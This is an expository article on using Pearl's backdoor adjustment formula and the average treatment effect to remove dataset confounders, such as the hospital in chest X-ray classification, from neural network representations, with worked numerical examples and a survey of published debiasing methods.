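# Backdoor adjustment and the average treatment effect as tools for removing dataset confounding from neural representations

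## Confounding, intervention and the backdoor formula

Backdoor adjustment is a formula from causal inference that gives the effect of one variable on another from non-experimental data, if the analyst has recorded the right other variables. Judea Pearl worked out the modern version in the 1990s, and health researchers routinely make the same kind of adjustment when they have no randomised trial. Since about 2020, many machine-learning researchers have built the formula into neural networks to try to remove biases learned from the training data.

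A neural network turns each input, such as an image, into a vector of numbers, its representation (M), and predicts an answer or label (A) from that vector. Sometimes another factor, called a confounder (C), influenced both the inputs and the labels of the training set. Examples are the hospital that supplied an X-ray and the scene in a photograph. A confounder makes features of M correlate with A even where they have no effect on A. Ordinary training fits the observational probability P(A|M), which is how often A occurs among the cases in which M was present, so the network learns this correlation too. The proposed remedy is to train or predict with the interventional probability P(A|do(M)), which is how often A would occur if someone set M from outside, whatever the value of C.

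Here "backdoor" refers to a path through a diagram and is unrelated to backdoor attacks, in which someone plants a hidden trigger in a model.

Statisticians use "treatment" for the variable whose effect they want to know and "outcome" for the variable it may affect, even outside medicine. Below, the treatment is M, or one feature of M, and the outcome is A.

### Two hospitals

In this example, a dataset has 1,000 chest X-rays, 500 from each of two hospitals. The feature M equals 1 if the network detects an opacity (a cloudy patch on the lung) and 0 otherwise. A equals 1 if the image is labeled "pneumonia" and 0 otherwise. C is the hospital.

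| Hospital | Opacity feature | X-rays | Labelled pneumonia | Share labelled pneumonia |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C = 1 | present (M = 1) | 400 | 280 | 0.7 |
| C = 1 | absent (M = 0) | 100 | 50 | 0.5 |
| C = 0 | present (M = 1) | 100 | 30 | 0.3 |
| C = 0 | absent (M = 0) | 400 | 40 | 0.1 |

Within each hospital, the feature raises the chance of a pneumonia label by 0.20. In the pooled data, 310 of the 500 images with the feature have the label (0.62), compared with 90 of the 500 without it (0.18), a difference of 0.44. The extra 0.24 arises because Hospital 1 has both more opacities and more pneumonia labels than Hospital 0.

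These numbers are invented, but the problem does occur in radiology. Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018), in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, used 158,323 radiographs from three institutions to test how well pneumonia networks generalize from one hospital system to another. Ben Ahmed, Goldgof and colleagues (2021), in *Discovery of a Generalization Gap of Convolutional Neural Networks*, found that COVID-19 classifiers had high accuracy on X-rays from the sources they were trained on but performed poorly on X-rays from new ones. Their explanation was that a network can learn differences between X-ray machines or in how patients are positioned. The hospital is a confounder because it influences the representation in this way and because hospitals also differ in the proportion of their patients who have the disease.

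### Causal graphs and the do-operator

A causal graph shows each variable as a point, with an arrow from one variable to another if the first may directly influence the second. The hospital graph has three arrows: C → M, C → A and M → A. Following the arrows must never lead from a variable back to itself, so the graph is called a directed acyclic graph. A variable's descendants are the variables that can be reached from it by following the arrows.

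As Pearl stresses in *Causal inference in statistics*, the assumptions of a causal graph lie in its missing arrows. A missing arrow means that one variable has no direct influence on another, whereas an arrow allows for an influence that may be weak or zero. The hospital graph has no arrow from M to C, because an opacity on an image does not decide which hospital took it. It also has no fourth variable with arrows into both M and A, which is a much stronger assumption. If age separately raised the rates of opacities and pneumonia labels in both hospitals, it would belong in the graph too. The graph has to come from knowledge of how the data arose, because the 1,000 X-rays could not reveal this omission. A graph with an arrow between every pair of variables is compatible with any table of counts.

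*Causal Diagrams* (2017) defines a path between two variables as any sequence of adjacent arrows, which may point either way. Two paths connect M and A here. The direct arrow M → A is the effect the analyst wants to estimate. The other path, M ← C → A, is a backdoor path because it begins with an arrow into M. It makes M and A associated even if M has no effect on A.

Selecting cases in which M equals 1 is different from intervening to set M to 1. *The Effects of Interventions*, a textbook chapter by Pearl, Glymour and Jewell (2016), illustrates this with ice cream sales and crime. Both rise in hot weather, so months with high ice cream sales also have more crime. Selecting the months with low sales only restricts the data to a subset of cases, whereas closing every ice cream shop would stop the weather from affecting sales and leave crime unchanged.

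The do-operator makes this precise. Suppose that a mechanism determines each variable from its direct causes and some random disturbance:

C = f_C(u_C)

M = f_M(C, u_M)

A = f_A(M, C, u_A)

The operation do(M = 1) replaces the equation for M with M = 1 and leaves the other two equations unchanged. On the graph, this erases only the arrows that point into M, here C → M. P(A|do(M = 1)) is the distribution of A in the altered model. It gives the share of all 1,000 X-rays that would carry a pneumonia label if someone gave every one of them the opacity feature and changed nothing else. Pearl first wrote set(x) for this operation and later do(x). He traces the idea of deleting an equation to the economists Strotz and Wold in 1960.

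### From P(A|M) to P(A|do(M))

The observational probability comes first, because anyone can compute it by counting. Divide the cases that share a value of M according to their value of C. The law of total probability then gives

P(A|M) = Σ_c P(A|M,c) P(c|M)

where Σ_c means a sum over all values c of the confounder. Of the 500 images with the feature, 400 come from Hospital 1 and 100 from Hospital 0, so P(A = 1|M = 1) is 0.7 × 0.8 + 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.62, the same figure as before.

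The same law holds in the cut graph, the one without the arrow C → M. With P_cut for probabilities in that graph, the definition of the do-operator gives

P(A|do(M)) = P_cut(A|M) = Σ_c P_cut(A|M,c) P_cut(c|M)

Once the arrow has gone, M carries no information about C, so P_cut(c|M) is simply P_cut(c). What remains is to replace the P_cut terms with quantities that the analyst can estimate from the original data, and Pearl, Glymour and Jewell do so with two facts about the cut graph:

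- P_cut(c) = P(c). The erased arrow played no part in determining C. Changing the feature on an image does not move it to the other hospital.
- P_cut(A|M,c) = P(A|M,c). The mechanism that produces A from M and C is the same as before. Within one hospital, the label depends on the feature in the same way whether the feature arose by itself or someone put it there.

Substituting both gives the backdoor adjustment formula, shown here below its observational counterpart:

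P(A|M) = Σ_c P(A|M,c) P(c|M)

P(A|do(M)) = Σ_c P(A|M,c) P(c)

The two lines differ in one factor, P(c|M) against P(c). Both are averages of the same within-hospital rates. The observational probability weights each hospital by its share of the images that have this value of M, and the interventional probability weights it by its share of all the images. In the example each hospital has a share of one half:

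P(A = 1|do(M = 1)) = 0.7 × 0.5 + 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.50

P(A = 1|do(M = 0)) = 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.30

The difference between these two numbers is the average treatment effect (ATE), the mean outcome if everyone got the treatment minus the mean outcome if no one did. In symbols it is E[A|do(M = 1)] − E[A|do(M = 0)], where E stands for the mean. For a yes-or-no outcome, the mean is the probability of "yes". Labrecque (2026), in *How do causal assumptions work?*, a tutorial for health researchers, stresses that the ATE compares the same group with itself under two scenarios, whereas the observed difference compares two different groups. The ATE of the opacity feature is 0.20 and the observed difference is 0.44. The backdoor path accounts for the extra 0.24. Hospital 1 supplies 80% of the images with the feature and 20% of those without it, a gap of 0.6, and its pneumonia rate is 0.4 higher at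 either value of M, so the path contributes 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24.

Confounding can also reverse the sign of an effect, which is known as Simpson's paradox. Pearl, Glymour and Jewell give an example in which 350 of 700 patients take a drug. Among men, 93% recover with the drug and 87% without it, and among women, 73% recover with it and 69% without it. Women take the drug far more often than men and recover less often, so the drug looks harmful in the pooled data, where about 78% of patients who take it recover, compared with 83% of those who don't. Averaging the rates for men and women by their shares of all 700 patients gives a recovery rate of 0.832 with the drug and 0.782 without it, an ATE of about +0.05.

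The formula has a second form, which reaches the same number by reweighting cases. Dividing and multiplying each term by P(M|c), the probability of the treatment within a stratum (a group of cases that share one value of the confounder), gives

P(A|do(M)) = Σ_c P(A,M,c) / P(M|c)

Statisticians call P(M|c) the propensity score. In Hospital 1 the feature is present in 80% of images, so each pneumonia image with the feature counts 1/0.8 = 1.25 times, and 280 of them count as 350. In Hospital 0 the feature is present in 20% of images, so each such image counts five times, and 30 count as 150. The total is 500 out of 1,000, or 0.50 again.

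When the hospital is unknown, whether 0.62 or 0.50 is the better prediction depends on how the feature is distributed across hospitals in the new X-rays. If the association between hospital and feature is unchanged, the correct probability for an image with the feature is 0.62. If each hospital still supplies half of the images but the feature is equally common in both, then P(c|M) equals P(c) and the correct probability is 0.50. A randomised experiment creates this second situation deliberately, so its analysis needs no adjustment. If an image with the feature is known to come from Hospital 0, the correct probability is 0.3.

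### The backdoor criterion

Real problems involve more than three variables, and an analyst must decide which of them to put in the place of C. Pearl introduced a graphical test for this, the backdoor criterion, in 1993. The definition below follows Pearl's *Causal diagrams for empirical research* (1995), which also states the adjustment formula as a theorem. In the notation used here, a set of variables C satisfies the backdoor criterion for the effect of M on A if

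1. no variable in C is a descendant of M, and
2. C blocks every path between M and A that contains an arrow into M.

The hospital meets both conditions because the opacity feature does not affect it and conditioning on it blocks the only backdoor path. A patient's blood pressure after taking a drug does not meet the condition on descendants, because the drug changes it.

Whether a set of variables blocks a path depends on the direction of the arrows along the path. If the arrows at a variable between the two ends do not both point into it, as with C in M ← C → A, including that variable in the set blocks the path. If both arrows point into it, the variable is a collider, a common effect of its neighbours on the path. A collider blocks the path unless the set includes it or one of its descendants.

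Pearl proved that if C satisfies the criterion, the causal effect is identifiable and equals Σ_c P(A|M,c) P(c). "Identifiable" means that the graph and the distribution of the recorded variables together determine a single value for the effect. Pearl presented the sum in 1995 as the standard adjustment that statisticians already used under a condition called ignorability, which Rosenbaum and Rubin had formulated in 1983. Ignorability is a judgment about outcomes that nobody observes, such as whether treated patients would have fared like the untreated ones without treatment. The criterion replaces that judgment with a step-by-step check on a diagram, which anyone who accepts the diagram can carry out.

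The direct causes of M, its parents in the graph, always satisfy the criterion, but other sets may too. In one example from Pearl, Glymour and Jewell, socioeconomic status affects both a patient's choice to take a drug and the patient's weight, and weight affects recovery. The study did not record socioeconomic status, but adjusting for weight still gives the correct effect, because weight lies on the backdoor path and the drug does not influence it. If two recorded sets both satisfy the criterion, the formula must give the same answer for each, so a mismatch is evidence against the graph. For cases where no recorded set satisfies the criterion, Pearl's paper also gives a front-door formula, which uses a recorded variable on the causal path.

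### Why adjusting for more variables is not always safer

Adjusting for every available variable can do damage, though it is a common instinct. *A Crash Course in Good and Bad Control* (Cinelli, Forney and Pearl, 2019) uses 17 small graphs to show when adjustment helps and when it hurts.

A mediator (B) is a variable through which the treatment acts on the outcome, as when a drug helps patients by lowering their blood pressure. Adjusting for a mediator removes part of the effect the analyst wants to measure. If the drug worked only by lowering blood pressure, patients with the same blood pressure would recover equally often whether or not they took it, and the adjusted effect would be zero even though the drug works.

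Adjusting for a collider has the opposite effect, creating an association where there was none. In Pearl's example, two fair coins are tossed independently. If we know that at least one shows tails, then learning that the first shows heads tells us that the second shows tails. The same thing can happen to a dataset before any analysis begins. If an archive keeps an X-ray only when it shows an opacity or has a pneumonia label, then every image in the archive without an opacity has the label, even if opacities and labels were unrelated in the hospitals.

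Cinelli and colleagues show that excluding variables that come after the treatment is not enough to avoid bias. In one of their graphs, a variable precedes the treatment and is associated with both treatment and outcome, so a traditional textbook would recommend adjusting for it. But the variable is a collider, the common effect of two unrecorded causes, and influences neither treatment nor outcome itself. One of its causes also influences the treatment, and the other the outcome. The unadjusted estimate is correct, and adjusting for the collider biases it by opening a path between treatment and outcome. A collider that is also a common cause of treatment and outcome must be adjusted for, together with one of its own causes to close the path that this adjustment opens.

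Adjusting for other variables leaves the estimate unbiased but changes its precision. The estimate of the ATE becomes more precise after adjusting for a variable that influences only the outcome. Adjusting for a variable that influences only the treatment makes the estimate less precise, because it removes some of the variation in the treatment. If there is also an unrecorded confounder, adjusting for such a variable in a linear model magnifies the bias from that confounder. This matters for neural networks because their designers can easily add dozens of variables without drawing a causal graph.

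### Overlap and accurate records

Even with the right graph and adjustment set, the backdoor formula requires every treatment value to occur in every stratum, because otherwise P(A|M,c) is undefined for some strata. This condition is called overlap, or positivity. For a binary treatment, it means 0 < P(M = 1|c) < 1 for every c that occurs. If Hospital 0 had produced no X-rays with the opacity feature, there would be no rate of 0.3 to average, and we could not compute P(A|do(M = 1)) from the data.

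Software does not necessarily give a warning. Labrecque imagines a prenatal programme that only tertiary hospitals (large specialist centres) adopted. A regression that adjusts for hospital type still returns an effect estimate, in this case zero, but the estimate applies only to tertiary hospitals. Whether the programme would help elsewhere remains unknown, but a reader of the regression output would conclude that it had no effect anywhere.

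Thin overlap is a milder version of the same trouble. Vovk and Wang (2026), in *Confidence intervals for causal effects in sequential decision making*, derive an interval for the backdoor formula that is valid at any sample size. When treatment, outcome and confounder are all yes-or-no, its half-width is

2 √(ln(6/δ) / (2N)) + Σ_c √(ln(6/δ) / (2n_c))

where N is the number of cases, n_c is the number of cases in stratum c that have the treatment value in question, and 1 − δ is the confidence level. At the 95% level the estimate of 0.50 for the 1,000 X-rays comes with a margin of 0.33 on either side. The interval is a cautious one, since it rests on a worst-case inequality, but its parts show where the uncertainty comes from. The 100 images with the feature from Hospital 0 contribute 0.15 to the margin, and the 400 from Hospital 1 contribute 0.08. With only 10 images in the smaller group,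 its contribution alone would be 0.49. With none, the interval is infinitely wide.

Overlap becomes harder to satisfy as the number of variables grows. *A Survey on Causal Inference* (2020) reports that with many variables the condition is stronger than researchers tend to expect, because it limits how far the treated and untreated cases may differ overall. The survey recommends dropping cases in regions without overlap (trimming) or removing variables that predict only the treatment. A learned representation often has hundreds of dimensions. If the whole vector is the treatment, almost no value occurs more than once, so almost none can appear in every stratum.

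The formula also assumes accurate records. In Labrecque's example, the programme lowers newborn deaths by 0.3 per 1,000. If the data misclassify 10 of the 50 hospitals in each group, the estimate shrinks to 0.18, and a modest undercount of deaths brings it down to 0.09. Errors in the confounder also distort the estimate. Suppose the dataset named the wrong hospital for one X-ray in five, at random. Adjusting for the recorded hospital would then give a difference of 0.38 where the true ATE is 0.20, so the adjustment would remove only about a quarter of the 0.24 added by confounding. Many datasets used to train networks don't record the confounder at all.

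## What the variables stand for in a neural network

The backdoor formula can be computed for any three recorded variables, but the result is the effect of a representation on a label only if the assumed causal arrows between M, A and C are correct. In a neural network, it is often unclear even what these variables represent.

### The causal graphs that researchers draw

For photographs, researchers often let C stand for the scene. *Causal reasoning in typical computer vision tasks* (Zhang, Sun and colleagues, 2023) describes a network that learned to recognise sheep from pictures taken on grassland and then fails on a sheep in the snow. Its graph has arrows from the scene to the image, from the scene to the label and from the image to the label. The arrow from the scene to the image is justified, because the grass is in the pixels. The arrow from the scene to the label makes sense as shorthand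 for a longer route, since grassland makes it more likely that the animal in front of the camera is a sheep, and the animal determines the label. But the animal also determines much of the image, and the graph has no variable for it. The arrow from the image to the label is the hardest to justify. Zhang and colleagues describe it as the goal of a vision task, finding a suitable label for an image, but that goal does not show that images cause labels.

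*Causal-LLaVA* (2025), a paper about models that take both images and text, uses the objects that tend to appear together in the training set as the confounder. For example, chairs often appear with tables, so the network links the features of a chair to "table". This works as a confounder if C means "which other objects are in this picture", but not if C means the rate at which chairs and tables appear together. That rate has one value for the whole dataset, so it cannot make M and A vary together from picture to picture.

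The same difficulty arises when C is the pretraining data. Yue, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Interventional Few-Shot Learning*, study networks that learn new classes from one or five examples each, after pretraining on a large dataset. They found that a stronger pretrained network raised average accuracy but lowered it on test images unlike the few training examples. In their illustration, the training pictures of dogs mostly show yellow grass, and the network then takes a lion in yellow grass for a dog. In their graph, C is the pretrained knowledge, meaning the pretraining dataset and the network it produced. C influences the features M, and both influence a mediator B, which is M re-expressed in patterns learned during pretraining. M and B then determine A. (Fixing M and C also fixes B, so the presence of B in their formula does not remove any of the effect.)

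The arrow C → M holds because the pretrained network computes the features. The route C → B → A holds if A is the classifier's score, as Yue and colleagues define it, but not if A is the true label, because a pretraining set cannot influence whether the animal in a new photograph is a lion. Within one experiment, every image passes through the same pretrained network, so C has a single value. Yue and colleagues therefore create strata by dividing up the network's feature dimensions or its pretraining classes.

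*Unbiased Reasoning for Knowledge-Intensive Tasks in Large Language Models* (2025) has a similar graph for text, in which bias the model learned from web text is an unobserved common cause of the question and the answer. Regularities in web text shaped both the questions and the answers in the training data, but the bias inside a finished model does not affect what a user types.

In visual question answering, a network merges an image and a question into one vector M and produces an answer A from it. The suspected confounder C is usually a pattern in the wording of the questions, sometimes combined with a pattern in the images. Patil, Maharana and Bansal (2023), in *Debiasing Multimodal Models via Causal Information Minimization*, draw arrows from C to both M and A. One of their examples is a network trained mostly on questions about central objects, which struggles when asked for the colour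 of an obscure one. The arrow C → M is plausible because the network computes M from the question. The arrow C → A is partly legitimate because the answer should depend on the wording. For example, a question that starts with "what colour" should get a colour.

*Eliminating the Language Bias for Visual Question Answering with fine-grained Causal Intervention* (2024) treats frequent patterns in the questions as C but describes only one route from them to the answer, through the merged vector M. A confounder of M and A also needs a route to A that bypasses M. The paper gives keywords such a route, a direct arrow to the answer, and removes their influence by subtraction. *Unveiling Cross Modality Bias in Visual Question Answering* (2023) offers a more convincing common cause, the experience of the annotator, who chose the question and wrote the answer. Datasets seldom include much information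 about that experience. *Disentangling Bias by Modeling Intra- and Inter-modal Causal Attention* (2025), on detecting sentiment in video, also acknowledges that its confounders, such as frequent words and visual backgrounds, are usually unobservable.

For medical scans, the hospital is a natural choice of C, and the arrow from it to the scan is well supported. The arrow from the hospital to the diagnosis needs more care, because hospitals seldom cause the disease. This arrow can stand for local habits in recording diagnoses, or for the kinds of patients who live nearby. If doctors send patients to a specialist hospital because of a diagnosis, the arrow runs from A to C, and the hospital is not a common cause of the scan and the diagnosis.

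*Chest X-ray Image Classification* (Nie, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) uses a different confounder for the same kind of image, namely letters printed on the scan and medical devices visible in it. In its graph, the scan has arrows to the disease features M and to these confounding features C, and both lead to A, so the backdoor path is M ← scan → C → A. The paper defines A as the network's prediction, which printed letters can influence even though they don't affect whether the patient is ill. A device such as a chest drain is often in the picture because a doctor has already found the disease, which would make C an effect of the true diagnosis.

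### The true label and the model's output

Several of these arrows are correct for the network's output but wrong for the true label, so the two need separate symbols. Below, A is the true or recorded label and Â is the network's output. *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI* (2019) explicitly treats the outcome as the output of the system and "not a property of the external world". In *Counterfactual VQA* (2020), the outcome is also a model output, the score the model gives an answer once someone has set the image and the question. *Unveiling Cross Modality Bias in Visual Question Answering* includes both A and Â in one graph.

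The hospital, which is the confounder, influences A through its patients and staff, independently of the network. It influences Â through the input image and through the network's weights, which were learned from data in which hospital and pneumonia were correlated.

This difference decides whether backdoor adjustment does anything. Suppose a network trained on the 1,000 X-rays bases its prediction on the opacity feature alone. It learns to output 0.62 for images with the feature and 0.18 for the others. After training the weights are fixed, so an image with the feature gets 0.62 whichever hospital took it. The rates in the two strata are equal, and the formula returns

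0.62 × 0.5 + 0.62 × 0.5 = 0.62

Adjustment leaves the ATE of the feature on the output at 0.62 − 0.18 = 0.44, which is the whole confounded difference. This is the feature's correct effect on the network's output. To get 0.50 and 0.30, the network has to estimate P(A|M,c) for the recorded labels separately in each hospital and then average over the hospitals.

Effects on Â are still worth knowing. *True to the Model or True to the Data?* (2020) recommends that a bank explaining its own model of loan defaults intervene on the model's inputs, because this assigns importance only to features the model uses. *Linking Model Intervention to Causal Interpretation in Model Explanation* (2024) warns that such an effect does not in general show that the feature causes the outcome in real life.

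### When the label causes the image

Even for the true label, the arrow M → A may point the wrong way. In *On Causal and Anticausal Learning*, Schölkopf, Janzing and colleagues (2012) give the example of handwritten digits. A person intends to write a 7, the intention moves the hand, and the movement produces the image, so the class causes the image. They call prediction causal when the input causes the label and anticausal when the label causes the input, and they consider anticausal prediction ubiquitous in machine learning.

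Pneumonia and opacities are a case of this if A is the disease itself, because the infection causes the cloudy patch. Painting a patch onto an X-ray would not make the patient ill, so P(A = 1|do(M)) equals P(A = 1), which is 400/1,000 = 0.40 with or without the patch, and the ATE is zero. The backdoor formula still returns 0.50 and 0.30. It fails because the arrow A → M is itself a backdoor path, with no variable on it to adjust for. The difference of 0.20 within each hospital is useful for diagnosis, but it is not an effect of the patch.

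Backdoor adjustment can make predictions worse. Suppose two hospitals are the same size, and 90% of patients in one and 10% in the other have pneumonia. In both, an opacity appears in the images of 90% of patients with pneumonia and 10% of those without. Among images with the opacity, the share with pneumonia is 0.99 in the first hospital and 0.50 in the second. The backdoor formula averages these to 0.74, while the pooled data give 0.90. In a new hospital where half of the patients have pneumonia and the opacity appears at the same rates, the correct figure is 0.90.

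A formula that fits the anticausal graph treats the label as the treatment. It averages P(M|A,c) over the confounder and then turns the result around with Bayes' rule:

P*(A|M) = P(A) Σ_c P(M|A,c) P(c) / Σ_a P(a) Σ_c P(M|a,c) P(c)

Liu, Chaudhary and Wang (2023), in *Towards Trustworthy and Aligned Machine Learning*, derive an expression of this kind, which describes data in which someone mixed objects and backgrounds at random before taking the photographs. It gives 0.90 in the example above. On the original 1,000 X-rays it gives 0.495 with the feature and 0.299 without it, almost the same as the backdoor formula. The direction of the arrow can therefore matter a lot or very little, depending on the data.

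Veitch, D'Amour and colleagues (2021), in *Counterfactual Invariance to Spurious Correlations*, show that the causal direction between input and label also determines how to train a network to be counterfactually invariant to a factor. A predictor has this property if changing the factor, with all else fixed, never changes the prediction. The input can cause the label, as when the text of a product review influences how many readers vote it helpful, or the label can cause the input, as when a film-goer's opinion, recorded as a star rating, influences the text of the review.

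Researchers cannot observe the same review with only the film's genre changed, so Veitch and colleagues derived conditions that they can check in ordinary data. If the label causes the input, an invariant prediction must be independent of the factor among cases with the same label. If the input causes the label and an unrecorded common cause links the label to the factor, the prediction must be independent of the factor overall. These conditions generally conflict. In the 1,000 X-rays, 66% of the images from Hospital 1 and 14% of those from Hospital 0 are labeled as pneumonia. Overall independence would require the network to predict the same average rate for both hospitals, although their rates differ. Veitch and colleagues' experiments on text classification supported the theory.

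They also proved that the best invariant predictor on the training data remains the best invariant predictor after the link between factor and label changes, provided the label frequencies stay the same. The proof needs no further conditions if the label causes the input, but if the input causes the label and there is confounding, it needs extra assumptions, including that the effects of the confounder and the input on the label add together.

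### The reply that M is decoded information

Many papers on backdoor adjustment still draw an arrow from input to label. Liu and colleagues instead draw a graph in which an unrecorded causal feature, such as a turtle's feet or shell, produces both the image and the label. Researchers cannot adjust directly for the confounders of a feature they have not observed, so, according to Liu and colleagues, the other papers implicitly redefine the causal feature as the information that the image conveys and the network decodes. This reverses the arrow between image and feature. The path from image to decoded information to label is then causal, with C as an ordinary confounder. *Confounder Identification-free Causal Visual Feature Learning* (2021) uses a graph of this form. *Causal Decoding for Hallucination-Resistant Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026) adopts what it calls the "recognition/inference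 view", which it describes as common in recent causal analyses of vision-language models.

One objection to this reply is that the label in a dataset exists before the network computes M, so M cannot have influenced it. M does come before the network's output Â, but adjusting has no effect in that case, as the calculation with 0.62 showed.

Liu and colleagues favour a more defensible version, in which the pixels cause a human annotator to choose a label. A is then the annotator's label, and M stands for the visible properties the annotator responds to. The effect is no longer empty, because editing the picture can change the label.

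Treating the scene as the confounder C is questionable, because an annotator who sees only the picture can respond to the scene only through its pixels. If annotators of sheep pictures look just at the animal, the scene affects the label only through what is visible of the animal, and the arrow C → A disappears. The network may still rely on grass, but grass is then the treatment, its effect on the label is zero, and the animal confounds grass and the label. An analyst would have to adjust for the animal rather than the scene.

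The reply works better for radiology. A radiologist may know the patient's history and follow a particular hospital's habits, so the hospital can influence the written diagnosis without going through the image.

### What it means to set a representation

Even once the graph is settled, do(M = m) has to correspond to something a person could do. M is a function of the input, so changing it requires changing the image or intervening inside the network. Overwriting the vector inside the network affects only Â. Changing the image leaves a choice, because many different images produce the same M. A researcher could edit in a realistic opacity, add some other grey smudge that happens to trigger the feature, or substitute a different patient's X-ray. Each of these sets the feature to 1, but a radiologist would respond differently to each.

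*What is causal about causal models and representations?* (Jørgensen, Gresele and Weichwald, 2025) shows how this gap can make a causal claim untestable. In an example dialogue, Sofia is sure that one quantity causes another and predicts what will happen if Omar sets the second to 5. Omar does something that makes the second quantity 5, and the prediction fails. Sofia answers that he must have changed the first quantity too, and has him try again until the result matches her prediction.

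They prove more generally that if an action counts as an intervention only when it changes exactly what the model's own definition says an intervention changes, then every causal model that fits the observational data passes every test. They also prove that any way of matching actions to interventions that meets four seemingly desirable requirements is circular in this sense, and they examine five ways that avoid the circularity by giving something up. A neural network study should therefore state the permitted action in advance, for example "a radiologist edits the lung region and nothing else". Otherwise, a reported P(A|do(M)) is compatible with any experimental result.

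*Desiderata for Representation Learning* (2021) gives conditions under which observational data determine the effect of setting a representation M. One is pinpointability, which means that the input reveals the value of the confounder, as when an X-ray shows which hospital took it. Another is overlap, which means that the pixels M depends on can still take all their values once the confounder is known. These conditions are hard to meet together. If the image reveals the hospital and M uses the whole image, M will probably reveal the hospital too, and then no image from the other hospital has the same M. The paper's example of a representation more likely to meet both conditions depends on only a few pixels that are far apart.

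*Causal Attention for Unbiased Visual Recognition* (2021) warns that extracting C from the same image as M also risks adjusting for a mediator by mistake. For example, a vector meant to describe the scene could easily also encode features of the sheep's wool.

### Which probability a network should predict

Most users of a classifier want correct labels for new inputs and don't plan to intervene on M. For them, P(A|do(M)) matters as a forecast for changed conditions. Zhang and colleagues note that P(A|M) carries over properly from training to test data only if the two have the same distribution, and in that case no prediction from M can do better on average.

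The two-hospital example shows how large the trade-off is. The table gives the mean squared difference between the predicted probability and the label (0 or 1), so lower is better. Each hospital supplies half of the images, the feature is present in half of them, and the rates within each hospital are unchanged.

| Images with the feature that come from Hospital 1 | Correct probabilities (with, without the feature) | Error when predicting P(A\|M) | Error when predicting P(A\|do(M)) |
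|---|---|---|---|
| 80%, as in training | 0.62, 0.18 | 0.192 | 0.206 |
| 50% | 0.50, 0.30 | 0.244 | 0.230 |
| 20% | 0.38, 0.42 | 0.297 | 0.254 |

The adjusted prediction performs slightly worse than the unadjusted one on test data that resembles the training data, but it performs better, sometimes much better, when the link between hospital and feature weakens or reverses.

Yue and colleagues argue that the choice stops mattering with enough data. On a five-class task, a classifier with 550 training images per class reached 95% accuracy, while one with five reached 79%. They attribute the gap to P(A|M) approximating P(A|do(M)) when there are many examples. The hospital counts are a counterexample, because multiplying every count by 1,000 leaves P(A = 1|M = 1) at 0.62. More data bring an estimate closer to P(A|M), which improves accuracy on a test set that has the same associations as the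 training set.

The adjustment also protects against a shift only if P(A|M,c) stays the same while P(M|c) changes. Schölkopf and colleagues argue that we should expect this stability when the input causes the label, because the mechanism that produces the label does not depend on how often each input occurs. For example, an annotator who labels what is visible should label the same way when the mix of pictures changes. When the label causes the input, as when a disease causes an opacity, P(M|A,c) stays fixed instead, and P(A|M,c) rises as the disease becomes more common.

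## Adjustment when the confounder is recorded

Some datasets record the confounder for every training example. An X-ray archive, for example, usually stores which hospital took each image. The analyst can feed these values to the network, use them to weight the training examples, or remove their influence from the features. These procedures don't all estimate the same quantity, and some need the confounder's value for every new case.

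### Fitting with the confounder, then averaging

The most direct procedure follows the backdoor formula term by term:

1. Train the classifier on M together with the recorded c, so that it estimates P(A|M,c).
2. Estimate P(c) by the share of training examples with each value of c.
3. For a new input, compute the prediction once for every value of c, and average the results with the weights P(c).

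For the 1,000 X-rays, this again gives 0.50 and 0.30, provided that step 1 reproduces the four rates within the hospitals. But a real classifier restricts the form that P(A|M,c) can take. The last layer of most classifiers is effectively a logistic regression, which adds up the contributions of its inputs and converts the total into a probability. With only the feature and the hospital as inputs, it cannot match the four rates exactly, and the averages become 0.485 and 0.285, though the ATE is still 0.20. Letting the effect of the feature differ between the hospitals restores the exact figures.

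Virgile Landeiro and Aron Culotta introduced this procedure to text classification in 2016. In *Controlling for Unobserved Confounds in Classification Using Correlational Constraints* (2017), they classified Twitter users from their tweets, with gender as the confounder. Gender correlated strongly with the label in the training data but only weakly in the test data. Averaging over the recorded gender raised the F1 score, which combines precision and recall on a scale from 0 to 1, from 0.79 to 0.85. When they randomly corrupted some of the gender records, the F1 score fell quickly as the errors increased, and its standard deviation rose from 0.028 to 0.062 with one record in five wrong.

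The procedure has a deeper weakness when M contains many features. If the confounder can be inferred from M, the network can learn the same association from M or from the recorded value, and averaging removes only the part it learned from the recorded value. Suppose that every X-ray from Hospital 1 has a letter printed in the corner. The label's probability is 0.4 higher in Hospital 1, but the training data cannot be used to tell whether this difference comes from the letter or the recorded hospital, because the two always agree. If the network relies on the recorded hospital, every image with an opacity gets 0.50 after averaging. If it relies on the letter, averaging changes nothing, and the image gets 0.7 or 0.3 depending on the letter. Overlap fails here because each value of M occurs in only one hospital.

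*Backdoor Adjustment of Confounding by Provenance for Robust Text Classification* (Ding, Sheng and colleagues, 2023) influences this choice by multiplying the inputs that record the source by a constant v. Its logistic regression penalises large coefficients, and an input on a larger scale needs a smaller coefficient to have the same effect. In the printed-letter example, a penalty on squared coefficients gives the recorded hospital v²/(1 + v²) of the credit, which is one half for v = 1 and 99% for v = 10.

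Ding and colleagues trained classifiers to detect mentions of drug abuse in 4,405 social-history sections from clinical notes. Drug abuse was mentioned in 41.1% of the notes from a university medical centre and 19.8% of those from an intensive-care database, a difference they attribute mainly to how the two sites sampled their notes. They fixed the rates in the training set at 50% and 20% and varied the ratio between them in the test sets, for 1,287 combinations in all. When the intensive-care notes supplied more of the positive cases than in training, the adjusted classifier kept its performance while the ordinary one got worse. The adjusted classifier's advantage in area under the precision-recall curve (1 is perfect) reached 0.02 to 0.04 with simple word indicators and 0.04 to 0.06 with text vectors from a pretrained network. When the gap between the sites widened in the original direction,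 the ordinary classifier was better by 0.01 to 0.02. The two-hospital example showed the same pattern.

Zhang, Sang and colleagues (2023), in *Benign Shortcut for Debiasing*, applied the idea to images and intervened at prediction time. They aimed to predict attributes such as "blond" from photographs in CelebA, a collection of celebrity faces, without relying on gender. During training, they appended to each image's features a vector that coded the recorded gender, all zeros for one gender and all ones for the other. At prediction time, they replaced it with the average of the two, a vector of 0.5s, for every image. This approximates the average over c in a single pass and doesn't require knowing the gender of the person in a new photograph.

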